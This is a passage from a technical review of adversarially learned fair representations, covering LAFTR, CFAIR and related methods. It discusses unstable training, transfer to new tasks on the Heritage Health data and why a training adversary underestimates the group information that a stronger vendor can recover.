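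Cross-entropy weights each group in proportion to its size, so the encoder gains little by hiding a small group. In the example, the most it can gain by hiding group membership is 0.199, compared with 0.693 if the groups were equally large. The same γ therefore produces less fairness. Weighting the two groups equally within the cross-entropy fixes this. The adversary's outputs become 0.38 and 0.93, and even thresholding them at 0.5 reveals the whole gap.

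Absolute error, however, can be hard to optimise with gradients, as Madras and colleagues concede. Suppose an adversary with the usual sigmoid output gives 99% probability to the wrong group. The gradient with respect to the sigmoid's input is 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01, for absolute error and 0.99 for cross-entropy, so gradient descent corrects the mistake about a hundred times more slowly under absolute error.

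Creager, one of LAFTR's inventors, repeats the objection about unequal groups in the thesis *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023) but omits the numerical example.

### Unequal groups in the adversary's data

An owner can also balance the groups by choosing the adversary's training data. Beutel, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations* (2017), using the Adult dataset, where about two thirds of the people are men. They kept the cross-entropy loss and gave the adversary its own small dataset, usually of 2,000 people. One version of this small dataset had the same proportion of men as the full data, and the other had equal numbers of men and women. They trained each model ten times and averaged the results.

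Balanced data made the adversary's effect much stronger. Every measure of fairness improved more than with unbalanced data, and the results varied less between runs, but accuracy also fell further. The extra fairness may therefore come partly from trading away more accuracy, which raising γ could also do. The smaller variation between runs is a clearer gain.

The adversary's effect also depends on the outcomes in its training data. When Beutel and colleagues trained the adversary only on people with high incomes, the gap among high earners shrank most, and training it only on people with low incomes did the same for low earners. The choice of training data is therefore a way to choose between versions of equal opportunity.

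Beutel and colleagues also found that 500 people, or 1.5% of the training data, were usually enough for a significant effect. This helps an owner who knows the sensitive attribute for only a few people. Creager lists the need for demographic labels as an obstacle to using fair representations in practice.

### An adversary that sees only predictions

Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, give the adversary the classifier's output rather than an intermediate representation. If the goal is equalized odds, the adversary also receives the true outcome Y.

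For yes-or-no decisions, the best such adversary's score is the classifier's own unfairness, so this method amounts to the fairness penalty on one classifier described earlier. Zhang and colleagues give their adversary the classifier's continuous score, so the penalty can cover every possible cut-off on that score. Another vendor can still use information in Z that this classifier ignores, so the method is enough for an organisation that makes its own predictions but not for a data owner who releases Z.

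"Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning" changes the classifier's gradient before each update. It removes the part that lies along the adversary's gradient, because a step that improves the classifier may also help the adversary. It then adds a term that directly increases the adversary's loss.

On Adult, they trained a logistic regression to predict income with equalized odds between the sexes. Accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%.

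| | Women, before | Men, before | Women, after | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 0.025 | 0.092 | 0.065 | 0.070 |
| False negative rate | 0.449 | 0.367 | 0.446 | 0.435 |

The equalized odds distance fell from 0.149 to 0.016. Much of this drop came from the classifier making more mistakes. It wrongly predicted high incomes for more women and missed more high-earning men. The share of high-earning women it missed hardly changed.

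A smaller experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows why an encoder may benefit from receiving A as an input. They generated data with a group label r, equal to 0 or 1, and a measurement u that was on average one unit higher in group 1. An ordinary model gave positive weight to both. The adversarially trained model used roughly 0.6u − 0.6r, and u − r has the same distribution in both groups. The model needed r as an input to cancel the group's influence on u.

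### A separate adversary for each outcome

Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, combine equal weighting with cross-entropy in a method called CFAIR. It uses two adversaries that see Z, one for people with Y = 0 and one for people with Y = 1. The encoder and classifier minimise

BER(Y) − λ × [BER(A among people with Y = 0) + BER(A among people with Y = 1)]

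while the adversaries maximise it. BER is the balanced error rate, here the sum of the two error rates rather than their average. Minimising it directly is computationally intractable, so Zhao and colleagues replace it with cross-entropy and divide each class's loss by the class's frequency.

CFAIR also balances the classifier's own loss, because Zhao and colleagues want the two groups to have equal overall error rates as well as equalized odds. Under exact equalized odds,

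difference in error rates = |p₀ − p₁| × |false positive rate − false negative rate|

where p₀ and p₁ are the groups' shares of people with Y = 1. The results of Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem. Their final classifier nearly satisfies equalized odds, but it is wrong about 18% of men and 11% of women. It misses high earners far more often than it misclassifies low earners, and there are more high earners among the men. A balanced loss gives both kinds of mistake equal weight and so tends to bring their rates closer together.

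Zhao and colleagues compared CFAIR with LAFTR and with a variant, CFAIR-EO, that balances only the adversaries' losses. On Adult, every method except CFAIR left a gap of about 0.12 between men's and women's error rates. CFAIR cut the gap to almost 0 at the highest λ but made substantially more errors in total. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether criminal defendants will reoffend within two years, the outcomes and groups are more evenly balanced, and CFAIR lost the least accuracy of the fair methods.

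CFAIR-EO also reduced the equalized odds gap on Adult more than LAFTR did. Zhao and colleagues credit both the second adversary and the use of cross-entropy, but the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. The ranking also does not hold on every dataset. In *Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization*, An, Ding and colleagues (2022) used both methods to classify face photographs by gender, with race as the sensitive attribute. The gap, averaged over the two outcomes, was 4.8 percentage points with no fairness method, 2.4 with LAFTR and 4.8 with CFAIR, at similar accuracy. An owner choosing between the losses therefore has to test them on their own data.

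### Why training is unstable

A small example shows how alternating encoder and adversary steps can fail to settle. Let Z be 0 or 1, and let d be the share of group 1 with Z = 1 minus the share of group 0 with Z = 1. The worst-case unfairness is |d|. The adversary guesses group 1 with probability (1 + w)/2 when Z = 1 and (1 − w)/2 when Z = 0, so its score is d × w. In each round, the encoder lowers d by half of w, and the adversary then raises w by half of the new d. The first round starts with d = 0.3 and w = 0.

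| Round | d | w | Adversary's score | Worst-case unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 4 | −0.06 | 0.28 | −0.02 | 0.06 |
| 5 | −0.20 | 0.18 | −0.04 | 0.20 |
| 6 | −0.29 | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.29 |
| 7 | −0.31 | −0.12 | 0.04 | 0.31 |

The encoder overshoots, and by round 7 the gap is as large as at the start but favours the other group. Further rounds swing it back. In round 6, the worst-case unfairness is 0.29, but the adversary's score is close to 0 because the adversary is still adjusting to the reversal. An owner who stopped at round 6 and trusted the score would release a very unfair representation.

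In real training, other terms in the objective and changing step sizes can damp these swings, but researchers report similar trouble. Zhang and colleagues call adversarial training "hard to get right and often touchy", and found that poor settings made it diverge quickly. Their first attempts at equalized odds often ended closer to demographic parity. They got better results by increasing the weight on the adversary over time while reducing the classifier's step size.

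The encoder and adversary also need to be well matched. Edwards and Storkey explain that an adversary that is too good leaves the encoder with weak gradients, and one that is too poor gives it uninformative ones. They found that it sometimes helped to pause the adversary when its accuracy rose above a threshold such as 90%, and to pause the encoder when that accuracy fell below a threshold such as 60%. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) instead dampens the interaction between the encoder and the adversary, and reports better hiding of the sensitive attribute and better reconstruction than the earlier approach. However, the encoder grows more complex during training, which makes it less efficient to use.

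### The Adult experiment

Madras and colleagues tested LAFTR on the Adult dataset in 2018, with income above $50,000 as the outcome and sex as the sensitive attribute. They wanted to know whether a vendor that ignores fairness would still end up with a fair classifier, and whether each fairness criterion needs its own adversary score.

They first trained an encoder that received both X and A, with α = 1, β = 0 and values of γ between 0.1 and 4. The networks had one hidden layer of eight units, and the representation had eight numbers. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, without a fairness term, on its output for people who were not in the encoder's training data. Finally, they measured that classifier's accuracy and fairness on test data.

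Because training was unstable, they saved the encoder every 50 passes through the data. They trained seven classifiers on each saved version and kept the version whose classifiers had the lowest median sum of error and unfairness on validation data. They trained seven more classifiers on it and reported the medians. For each adversary score, they plotted only the settings that no other setting beat on both accuracy and fairness.

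The plots compared adversaries trained for demographic parity, equalized odds and equal opportunity on all three criteria. When unfairness was low, the adversary designed for a criterion tended to give the highest accuracy at a given level of unfairness on that criterion. For demographic parity, LAFTR's score also tended to do better than Edwards and Storkey's cross-entropy when unfairness was low. The results were less consistent when unfairness was higher, which Madras and colleagues attribute to unstable training.

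The experiment supports matching the adversary's score to the fairness criterion, but it is a weak test of the owner's promise. The selection procedure favoured encoders that scored well on the fairness criterion shown in the plots. The simulated vendor was indifferent to fairness rather than adversarial, and its classifier had a single hidden layer half as wide as the representation. The classifier also predicted income, the outcome the owner had used to train the encoder.

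## Fair predictions on tasks the owner did not foresee

A data owner who supplies many vendors can't train a new encoder for each vendor's label, so Madras and colleagues also tested what they call fair transfer. The owner trains one encoder using a label Y they already have, then freezes it. Each vendor receives the encoded data, adds its own label Y′ and trains an ordinary classifier with no fairness term. Transfer succeeds if these classifiers are fair and still reasonably accurate.

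### What the encoder has to keep

If LAFTR trains with a classifier but no decoder, its objective rewards only information that helps predict Y. Training therefore removes any other information that helps the adversary predict A, even if another vendor needs it.

*Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* (Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) describes an extreme case of this. If an owner judges a representation only by how accurately and fairly a classifier predicts Y from it, the owner could replace each person's record with that classifier's yes-or-no prediction and get the same result. The single bit would also be easier to check, because only four yes-or-no classifiers can be built on it. But a vendor with a different task would receive almost nothing useful.

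Madras and colleagues therefore set the decoder's weight, β, to 1. They use reconstruction as a proxy for the unknown tasks, because a representation that preserves most of X also preserves most of what X can predict. *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations* (2020) adds a decoder for the same reason but aims for individual fairness, which requires similar people to receive similar predictions.

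They also set the classifier's weight, α, to 0 because this worked better in practice. They don't explain why, but one plausible reason is that the representation had only 20 numbers, and a classification term would have used some of them to predict Y. Training still used Y because the equalized odds adversary receives it as an input.

### The Heritage Health experiment

The Heritage Health dataset contains insurance claims and physician records for more than 60,000 patients. The original label was whether a patient's Charlson index, which estimates the risk of death over the next several years, was above zero. The sensitive attribute was age, split at 70. Each new label recorded whether a patient had made an insurance claim that year for a particular group of conditions. Madras and colleagues used the ten most common of the 46 groups and did not train the encoder on these labels. Each of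 the ten applied to between 9% and 60% of patients.

They trained the encoder with the equalized odds score and γ = 1. They then split the test set of about 20,000 examples into three parts to train, validate and test the vendors' classifiers, which each had one hidden layer.

They compared LAFTR with four other models:

- Raw data: a network predicts the new label directly from the original features.
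- Plain network: a network learns to predict the Charlson label, and the vendor uses its frozen internal layer as the representation.
- Penalised network: the same, with a penalty for unfair Charlson predictions.
- Output adversary: the same, with an adversary that receives only the Charlson prediction and the true label, similar to the method of Zhang and colleagues.

The table lists each new label by its code in the dataset and gives its equalized odds distance. The last row is calculated from the other ten.

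| New label | Raw data | LAFTR | Plain network | Penalised network | Output adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSC2A3 | 0.362 | 0.281 | 0.370 | 0.381 | 0.378 |
| METAB3 | 0.510 | 0.439 | 0.579 | 0.436 | 0.478 |
| ARTHSPIN | 0.280 | 0.188 | 0.323 | 0.373 | 0.337 |
| NEUMENT | 0.419 | 0.199 | 0.419 | 0.332 | 0.450 |
| RESPR4 | 0.181 | 0.051 | 0.160 | 0.223 | 0.091 |
| MISCHRT | 0.217 | 0.095 | 0.213 | 0.171 | 0.206 |
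| SKNAUT | 0.324 | 0.155 | 0.125 | 0.205 | 0.315 |
| GIBLEED | 0.189 | 0.110 | 0.176 | 0.141 | 0.187 |
| INFEC4 | 0.106 | 0.044 | 0.042 | 0.026 | 0.012 |
| TRAUMA | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.028 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| Mean | 0.261 | 0.158 | 0.244 | 0.232 | 0.249 |

LAFTR was fairer than the raw data on all ten labels and was the fairest model on seven. Its mean distance was 39% lower than that of the raw data, and the ten percentage reductions average about 41%. Madras and colleagues put the average improvement at about 20%, which doesn't match their table. They describe LAFTR's loss of accuracy as only marginally worse than that of the other models.

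Its clearest win was on NEUMENT, where its distance was 0.199, compared with 0.332 for the next best model. On SKNAUT its distance was 0.155, worse than the plain network's 0.125. Madras and colleagues suspect that some labels are easy to predict without using age as a shortcut, in which case an accurate classifier can be fair on its own. But an owner who doesn't know the task can't rely on this, since on NEUMENT the plain network was exactly as unfair as the raw data.

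LAFTR's predictions can be fairer than another model's and still be unfair. Its distance of 0.439 on METAB3 would result if a vendor's false positive and false negative rates each differed by 22 percentage points between the age groups. Madras and colleagues also give a single figure for each model and label, with no measure of how much it varies between training runs. Since adversarial training is unstable, small differences in the table may be due to chance.

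### Why a fair classifier did not leave a fair representation

The penalised network and the output adversary were both designed to make the Charlson predictions fair. On the new labels, their mean distances were 0.232 and 0.249, about the same as the 0.244 of the plain network, which had no fairness term.

As in the three-value example, a fair classifier can ignore group information that another vendor could use. Let a be a patient's age group and h a measure of illness that has the same distribution in both age groups for each value of the Charlson label. Suppose a network's internal layer holds two numbers, u = h + a and v = h − a. If the Charlson classifier uses only the sum u + v = 2h, its predictions are perfectly fair. But a new vendor can compute u − v = 2a and recover the age group exactly.

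LAFTR's better results than the output adversary's are the experiment's best evidence that the adversary should receive the whole representation.

### How much the representation revealed about age

Madras and colleagues also trained a new network to predict the age group from each representation. Its accuracy was 0.761 on LAFTR's representation and between 0.784 and 0.787 on the others. Always guessing the larger group gives about 0.74, so LAFTR seems to have left very little information about age in its representation.

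However, the earlier example with a 5% group showed that plain accuracy can miss a large gap when one group is much bigger than the other. Here too, an accuracy of 0.761 tells the owner little. Let p₀ and p₁ be the shares of younger and older patients whom the fresh network labels as older. Then

0.74 × (1 − p₀) + 0.26 × p₁ = 0.761

This holds if p₀ = 0 and p₁ = 0.08, but also if p₀ = 0.32 and p₁ = 1. The gap between the two shares could therefore be anything from 0.08 to 0.68. This gap is the demographic parity distance that a vendor could reach by copying the network. For an accuracy of 0.787, it could be anything from 0.18 to 0.71. LAFTR's representation may well have revealed less about age than the others, but these accuracies aren't enough to establish that. The network's accuracy on each age group would have given the gap directly.

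Madras and colleagues also measure leakage with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the two groups' averages over a family of smooth functions of Z. The MMD was 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ for LAFTR and 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ for a version of the output adversary with a decoder. But the fresh network predicted age from that version with an accuracy of 0.787, as high as for any model, so a tiny MMD is weak evidence that the groups look alike. The MMD also depends on the scale of Z. With the paper's fixed settings, dividing every number in the representation by 1,000 would bring the MMD close to zero without removing any information.

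### The theorem did not cover the new labels

The worst-case bound for equalized odds applies only to the outcome that the adversary receives, which in this experiment was the Charlson label. The vendors predicted insurance claims instead, so even a perfect adversary would not have bounded the distances in the table. LAFTR's fairness on the new labels was an empirical finding about ten labels in one dataset.

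Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021), in *Fair Representation*, point out that predictions can be as unfair as possible on equalized odds even if the representation contains no information about the sensitive attribute. Suppose Z records only whether a patient takes a certain drug, and half of each age group takes it, whatever their Charlson label. The demographic parity bound and the equalized odds bound for the Charlson label are then both 0. Suppose also that the younger patients who take the drug are exactly those with some new condition, while the older patients who take it are exactly those without the condition. If a vendor predicts the condition for exactly the patients who take the drug, it is right about every younger patient and wrong about every older one, so the predictions' equalized odds distance is 2, the maximum.

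The demographic parity bound does cover new tasks, because it involves no labels. Madras and colleagues say that their other adversary scores gave similar transfer results, but they published figures only for equalized odds. Lechner and colleagues prove that, except in trivial cases, no representation can guarantee equalized odds for two different tasks and also allow accurate predictions on both.

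### When fairness carries over

Madras and colleagues left open which tasks fair transfer works for. Shen and colleagues' partial answer is that the representation must also predict the new label well. Suppose Z has the same distribution in both groups and determines Y′ exactly. Then the people with Y′ = 1 are those whose Z falls in a certain set, and within that set Z still has the same distribution in both groups. The same is true for Y′ = 0, so every classifier on Z has equal error rates in both groups. This fails in the drug example because Z predicts the condition only when combined with the patient's age.

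This ideal case requires the new label to be equally common in both groups. For other cases, Shen and colleagues calculate the worst-case equalized odds distance from how well Z predicts A, how well Z predicts Y′, and how common Y′ is in each group. The owner can train the encoder without Y′, but calculating this guarantee requires it.

The guarantees are often too loose to be useful. Shen and colleagues trained an encoder on Adult with a reconstruction loss and an MMD penalty instead of an adversary. A strong network predicted sex from the representation with a balanced accuracy of 57% and income with 68%. The measured equalized odds distance was about 0.05, but the guaranteed upper bound was 1.53 out of a possible 2. The bound was much tighter, about 0.18, on images of objects whose colour was statistically independent of the background. On those images, the balanced accuracy was 51% for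 the object's colour, which was the sensitive attribute, and 96% for the background.

Shen and colleagues regard the lack of a guarantee on other tasks as a small loss, since nobody is likely to use inaccurate predictions anyway. This may be true of many indifferent vendors, though a lender or advertiser can profit from a model that is only slightly better than chance. The argument doesn't apply to an adversarial vendor, which doesn't need accuracy.

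Pouget and colleagues tested transfer more systematically in 2024, using five methods other than LAFTR. They trained each method on the Charlson label, had vendors predict four of the ten claim labels, and measured demographic parity with age split at 60. They sorted the labels by how often each agreed with the Charlson label, from 70% for METAB3 to 50% for MSC2A3, and treated 50% agreement as independence. All five methods did reasonably well on METAB3 and much worse on MSC2A3. On weakly related labels, some vendors' predictions were less fair than those of a classifier trained on raw data.

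When Pouget and colleagues trained one of the methods, FARE, directly on each new label, it reached a reasonable balance of accuracy and fairness on all of them, so the labels themselves did not cause the difficulty. A more likely explanation is that an encoder trained on the Charlson label discards the features that a vendor with an unrelated task needs. The vendor then has to rely on what remains, which may include traces of age.

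This fits the decision to give LAFTR a decoder. Replacing FARE's label-based training with reconstruction improved its results on weakly related labels but worsened them on closely related ones. The same change brought only small gains for two other methods, which still did poorly on MSC2A3. In the 2018 experiment, LAFTR's improvement over raw data did not follow the order of relatedness. It was 14% on METAB3, 53% on NEUMENT, 33% on ARTHSPIN and 22% on MSC2A3. The two experiments don't contradict each other, because they used different age splits and fairness criteria, but relatedness to the original label is clearly not the only factor. LAFTR also doesn't always transfer well. When Luo and colleagues retested it in 2025, this time training it with the Charlson label, it violated their fairness limit more often on a new label than on the original one.

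An owner who already has labels for several tasks can train on all of them. In *Learning Fair and Transferable Representations*, Oneto, Donini and colleagues (2019) learn one representation shared across many tasks and prove bounds on accuracy and demographic parity for new tasks. Their approach relies on similarities between the tasks, so it is less useful to an owner whose next vendor may have an unrelated task.

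Sohn, Lin and Song (2026), in *Task-tailored Pre-processing*, argue that an owner who knows the label should not prepare the data for unknown tasks. Making all the data independent of the sensitive attribute is a stronger requirement than making predictions of one label independent of it, and they argue that it sacrifices too much accuracy. They alter the data only as far as that label requires, and derive conditions under which other vendors' models will also become fairer. These conditions cover new models for the same label but do not apply when vendors choose new labels, as in the Heritage Health experiment where the penalised network failed.

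The newest adversarial approach trains on thousands of synthetic tables instead of one real task. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) builds on networks trained this way, which read some labelled rows of a new table and predict the labels of the others without further training. For each synthetic table, Kenfack and colleagues pick a random column as the sensitive attribute and use gradient reversal to hide it. Their model, FairTFM, can therefore handle a sensitive attribute chosen when the model is used, whereas LAFTR's owner has to choose it before training.

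The evaluation of FairTFM covered 120 tasks from US census surveys, which combined five labels, three sensitive attributes and eight states, and 12 tasks from other datasets. On the census tasks, FairTFM reduced unfairness by 32% to 75% compared with the strongest ordinary model of this kind, while accuracy fell by 2% to 11%. Ordinary classifiers trained on its frozen internal representations also achieved competitive results when predicting income in Alabama.

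To measure leakage, Kenfack and colleagues trained a separate model to predict the sensitive attribute and scored it by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The AUC was 0.783 on the raw features and 0.542 on the representation with the strongest fairness setting. Unlike accuracy, AUC doesn't depend on the sizes of the groups. If no model could do better, an AUC of 0.542 would limit the demographic parity distance between the two groups to 2 × 0.542 − 1, or about 0.08. But the researchers tried only one kind of model and provide no worst-case guarantee.

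FairTFM also suits the data owner less well than LAFTR. It needs labelled examples of the new task before it can produce a representation, so a vendor would have to give the owner its labels. A bank that wants to keep its loan records confidential could not use it this way.

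## Vendors stronger than the training adversary

The worst-case theorem assumes the best possible adversary, so a data owner who relies on a weaker one will report too little unfairness.

An adversary can miss information about group membership because its model is too simple or was not fully optimized. It also learns from a finite sample, and a vendor with more data may find differences between the groups that the sample did not reveal. In addition, the encoder is trained to make this particular adversary fail. That failure is therefore weaker evidence that little group information is present than a classifier's failure on ordinary data would be, because the encoder may only have put the information into a form that this adversary can't use.

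### Adversaries that found almost nothing

Gitiaux and Rangwala measured the shortfall on two artificial datasets. Swiss Roll contains points on two rolled-up sheets in three dimensions, one sheet per group, with group 1's sheet shifted to one side. DSprites contains small black and white images of hearts, squares and ellipses. They used shape as the sensitive attribute and sampled the images so that shape correlated with horizontal position.

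They trained encoders against adversaries with seven hidden layers, using both the cross-entropy loss of Edwards and Storkey and the absolute error of Madras and colleagues. They then froze each encoder and trained a new classifier to predict the group from fresh data, as an adversarial vendor might. The table gives medians over 100 runs.

| Data | Adversary's loss | Disparity the adversary found | Disparity the new classifier reached |
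|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss Roll | Cross-entropy | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| Swiss Roll | Absolute error | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| DSprites | Cross-entropy | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| DSprites | Absolute error | 0.06 | 0.39 |

On Swiss Roll, the adversaries' balanced accuracy was about 0.52, and the new classifier's was about 0.90. An owner who trusted the adversaries would have promised near-perfect fairness for data from which the new classifier could usually predict the group.

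The experiment's design probably widened the gap. Unlike LAFTR's decoder, the one here did not receive A. Placing a point on the correct sheet requires knowing its group, so training favored an encoder that kept this information in a form that the decoder could use and the adversary could not. Gitiaux and Rangwala also built the new classifier on top of the frozen decoder, whose layers were already trained to decode the representation. A real vendor would not normally have the owner's decoder, but the worst case covers every classifier, including this one, so the adversaries' estimates were still far too low.

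### The same network, trained again

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, had earlier run a cleaner test, in which the later classifier had no advantage in size or data. They trained encoders on tweets to predict either whether a tweet was positive or negative, or whether it mentioned another user. The sensitive attributes were the author's race, gender and age band. (The race labels were estimates based on location and wording, so they partly record dialect.)

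The encoder was a small recurrent network, which reads a tweet word by word. The adversary had one hidden layer and trained through gradient reversal. Each dataset had about 160,000 training tweets and 10,000 test tweets, with equal numbers from each group. Accuracy therefore equals balanced accuracy, and guessing scores 50%.

The adversary's accuracy soon fell to around 50% and stayed there. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new network with the adversary's architecture on the same tweets. The last column gives the smallest worst-case unfairness consistent with the new network's accuracy.

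| Encoder's task | Sensitive attribute | New network's accuracy, no adversarial training | New network's accuracy, after adversarial training | Worst-case unfairness is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 0.12 |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 0.26 |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 0.17 |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 0.15 |

Adversarial training removed some information, but very little about gender and age. In the sentiment task, the new network's accuracy on race rose further, to 59.7%, on tweets not used to train the encoder.

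Neither the adversary's size nor overfitting explains the difference. The new network was no larger than the adversary. If the encoder and adversary had memorised the training tweets and removed the protected attribute only from those, a new network could not have predicted it from them. Elazar and Goldberg trained new networks on 90% of the training tweets, tested them on the other 10%, and still got accuracies between 58.1% and 64.3%. The remaining explanation is that the new network trained against a fixed encoder, while the adversary trained against one that kept changing. For the same reason, the adversary's score in the seven-round example of unstable training was close to zero when the real gap was 0.29.

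Strengthening the adversary helped only sometimes. Elazar and Goldberg increased its hidden units from 300 to as many as 8,000, which reduced leakage of gender but not of race. In the sentiment task, training against five adversaries at once lowered the new network's accuracy at predicting race from 56.0% to 54.8%. With ten adversaries, the encoder could no longer learn its main task. No setting worked best in every case, and none removed all the information about the protected attributes.

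Rare words seem to account for part of the leak. Ten separately trained networks made the same prediction of the author's race for some tweets and split evenly on others. The words in the tweets with matching predictions were significantly rarer. These words may have appeared too rarely in training for the encoder to learn to neutralise them.

Elazar and Goldberg advise against trusting the adversary's score and recommend checking with a separately trained classifier, preferably on unseen data. That check would have exposed every failure described so far. But the new classifier's score is also only a lower bound on how well the protected attribute can be predicted, since a vendor may train a better classifier.

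### Tests on language-model embeddings

More recent work applies the same test to embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) tried to hide gender in embeddings of short biographies and race in embeddings of tweets. They then trained several nonlinear classifiers to recover the hidden attribute and reported the result from the most accurate one. The embeddings came from BERT, GPT-2, Llama-3.2-1B and DeepSeek-7B, all small or old models by late 2026.

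On BERT, the best earlier method left that classifier 8 to 12 percentage points above chance, or 12 to 14 points when BERT was fine-tuned for the main task. One of the earlier methods, Adversarial Scrubbing, trains against an adversary much as LAFTR does. With two equal groups, 12 points above chance implies a worst-case unfairness of at least 0.24, so the problem that Elazar and Goldberg found remained.

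Akbari and colleagues' own method, Obliviator, replaces the adversary with a statistic called HSIC, a close relative of the MMD. With a suitable choice of functions, an HSIC of zero over the whole population means that Z is independent of A, but Obliviator estimates HSIC from a sample. It brought the classifiers down to about chance on all the datasets. However, "chance" here means the share of the largest group, and the Heritage Health results showed that plain accuracy can hide a gap when the groups are unequal.

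Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, report a better balance of hiding and usefulness than Obliviator. They train an encoder and a decoder with an HSIC penalty and, as in LAFTR, give the decoder the sensitive attribute. They prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and Z is independent of A, then Z keeps as much information about the original as any deterministic representation independent of A can. The proof assumes independence, which is the hard part for a data owner to establish, and Simai and colleagues acknowledge that training on a finite sample may not achieve it.

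### What a sample cannot reveal

An owner with unlimited computing power still has limited data. Suppose an encoder gives each person one of a million equally common codes, and everyone with the same code belongs to the same group. A coin flip decided each code's group, so no pattern in the codes predicts the group. Worst-case unfairness is 1, because a vendor with a full list of the codes and their groups could approve everyone in one group and refuse everyone in the other.

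An owner with n labelled people knows the group only for codes that appear in the sample. A new person's code is missing from the sample with probability (1 − 1/1,000,000)ⁿ, and any adversary then has to guess the person's group. On average, the best adversary therefore scores 1 minus this probability on new people.

| People in the sample | New people with an unseen code | Best adversary's expected score | Worst-case unfairness |
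|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99.0% | 0.01 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 90.5% | 0.10 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 36.8% | 0.63 | 1 |
| 5,000,000 | 0.7% | 0.99 | 1 |

An owner with 10,000 records would report almost perfect fairness, while a vendor with five million could discriminate almost perfectly.

The owner can't solve this by assuming the worst. If a separate coin flip decided each person's group, worst-case unfairness would be 0. But a sample in which no code appears twice would look the same as if each person's code determined their group, so no calculation on that sample can distinguish total unfairness from none.

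Gitiaux and Rangwala turn this into a theorem about how much information the encoder keeps. They measure it with the chi-squared mutual information between X and Z:

I = E[(p(z | x) / p(z) − 1)²]

where the average is over people x and representations z drawn independently. The ratio compares how likely z is for one person with how likely it is in the population. If everyone has the same distribution of Z, I is 0. If a deterministic encoder has K possible values, I is K − 1, however rare some of those values are.

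For any deterministic encoder and any method of building an adversary from n people, they prove that some population exists for which

expected shortfall ≥ (1 − 1/I)ⁿ

The shortfall is the true worst-case unfairness minus the disparity the adversary achieves. If an encoder never gives two different people the same code, the value of I can be infinite, and the shortfall can be arbitrarily close to 1 for any sample size. Gitiaux and Rangwala conjecture that the theorem also holds for randomised encoders.

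The condition rules out most ordinary encoders. For the shortfall to shrink in proportion to 1/√n in every population, the number I of different values of Z can't be much larger than 2n / ln n. With 100,000 people, that limit is about 17,000. A representation of eight numbers, each rounded to one of ten levels, has 100 million possible values.

But the theorem concerns the worst population, and the shortfall is usually smaller in real ones. People with similar representations often have similar chances of belonging to a group, so an adversary can generalise from its training records. Even infinite information does not always cause a large shortfall. Gitiaux and Rangwala describe an encoder with infinitely many values, in which the i-th value has probability 1/(i(i + 1)) and determines the group. Half of the people share the first value and a sixth share the second, so 10,000 training records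 would already include the values of about 99% of new people, although the paper states that every adversary scores zero on this encoder. An owner can rely on such regularity only if they know it holds for their data.

### Adding noise to the representation

Gitiaux and Rangwala address this by adding random Gaussian noise to every number in Z before releasing it. Suppose two people have representations 0.50 and 0.51, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. Their released values have almost the same distribution, so a vendor can no longer treat the two people very differently. The noise destroys the fine detail that the owner's sample was too small to check.

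It also removes the need to train an adversary. The owner knows the noise distribution, so they can estimate each group's distribution of released values by centring a Gaussian curve on each sampled person's encoding and averaging the curves. At each point, the adversary guesses the group with the higher average curve. During training, the encoder minimises the disparity computed from these curves.

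With noise, I is finite for every population as long as the representations have bounded length. If R is the length of the longest representation, σ is the noise's standard deviation, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of people in the two groups, then

expected shortfall ≤ 2 × exp(R² / 2σ²) × (1/√n₀ + 1/√n₁)

The bound on the shortfall shrinks as n^(−1/2), so four times as much data halves it. The number of dimensions does not appear in the bound. The difficulty is the exponential factor, which depends on how large the representations are relative to the noise.

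| R / σ | Bound with 10,000 people per group | People per group for a bound of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 4,300 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 87,000 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 13 million |
| 5 | 10,700 | 115 trillion |

A bound above 1 is useless, because unfairness can't exceed 1. At a ratio of 3, the noise is already severe, because in a ten-dimensional representation it typically has a length of about 3.2σ, which is more than the length of the longest representation. The proof in Gitiaux and Rangwala's appendix gives a larger exponent than their theorem does, which would make the requirements even stricter.

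The accuracy test on Adult used σ = 0.015 and about 34,000 training records. With these values, the bound falls below 1 only if no representation is longer than about 0.04. For realistic amounts of noise, the evidence for the method therefore comes from experiments.

Those experiments are encouraging, but the new classifier's disparity still exceeded the noise method's estimate on both datasets. On Swiss Roll, the estimate was 0.08 and the classifier reached 0.13, so the shortfall fell from about 0.75 to 0.05. On DSprites, the estimate was 0.14 and the classifier reached 0.20, so the shortfall fell from between 0.33 and 0.52 to 0.06. An owner who had promised either estimate would have broken the promise.

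However, reconstruction on Swiss Roll was much worse with noise. The reconstruction loss was 1.19, compared with 0.09 for the cross-entropy adversary and 0.02 for absolute error. On DSprites, it was 0.01 for all three methods.

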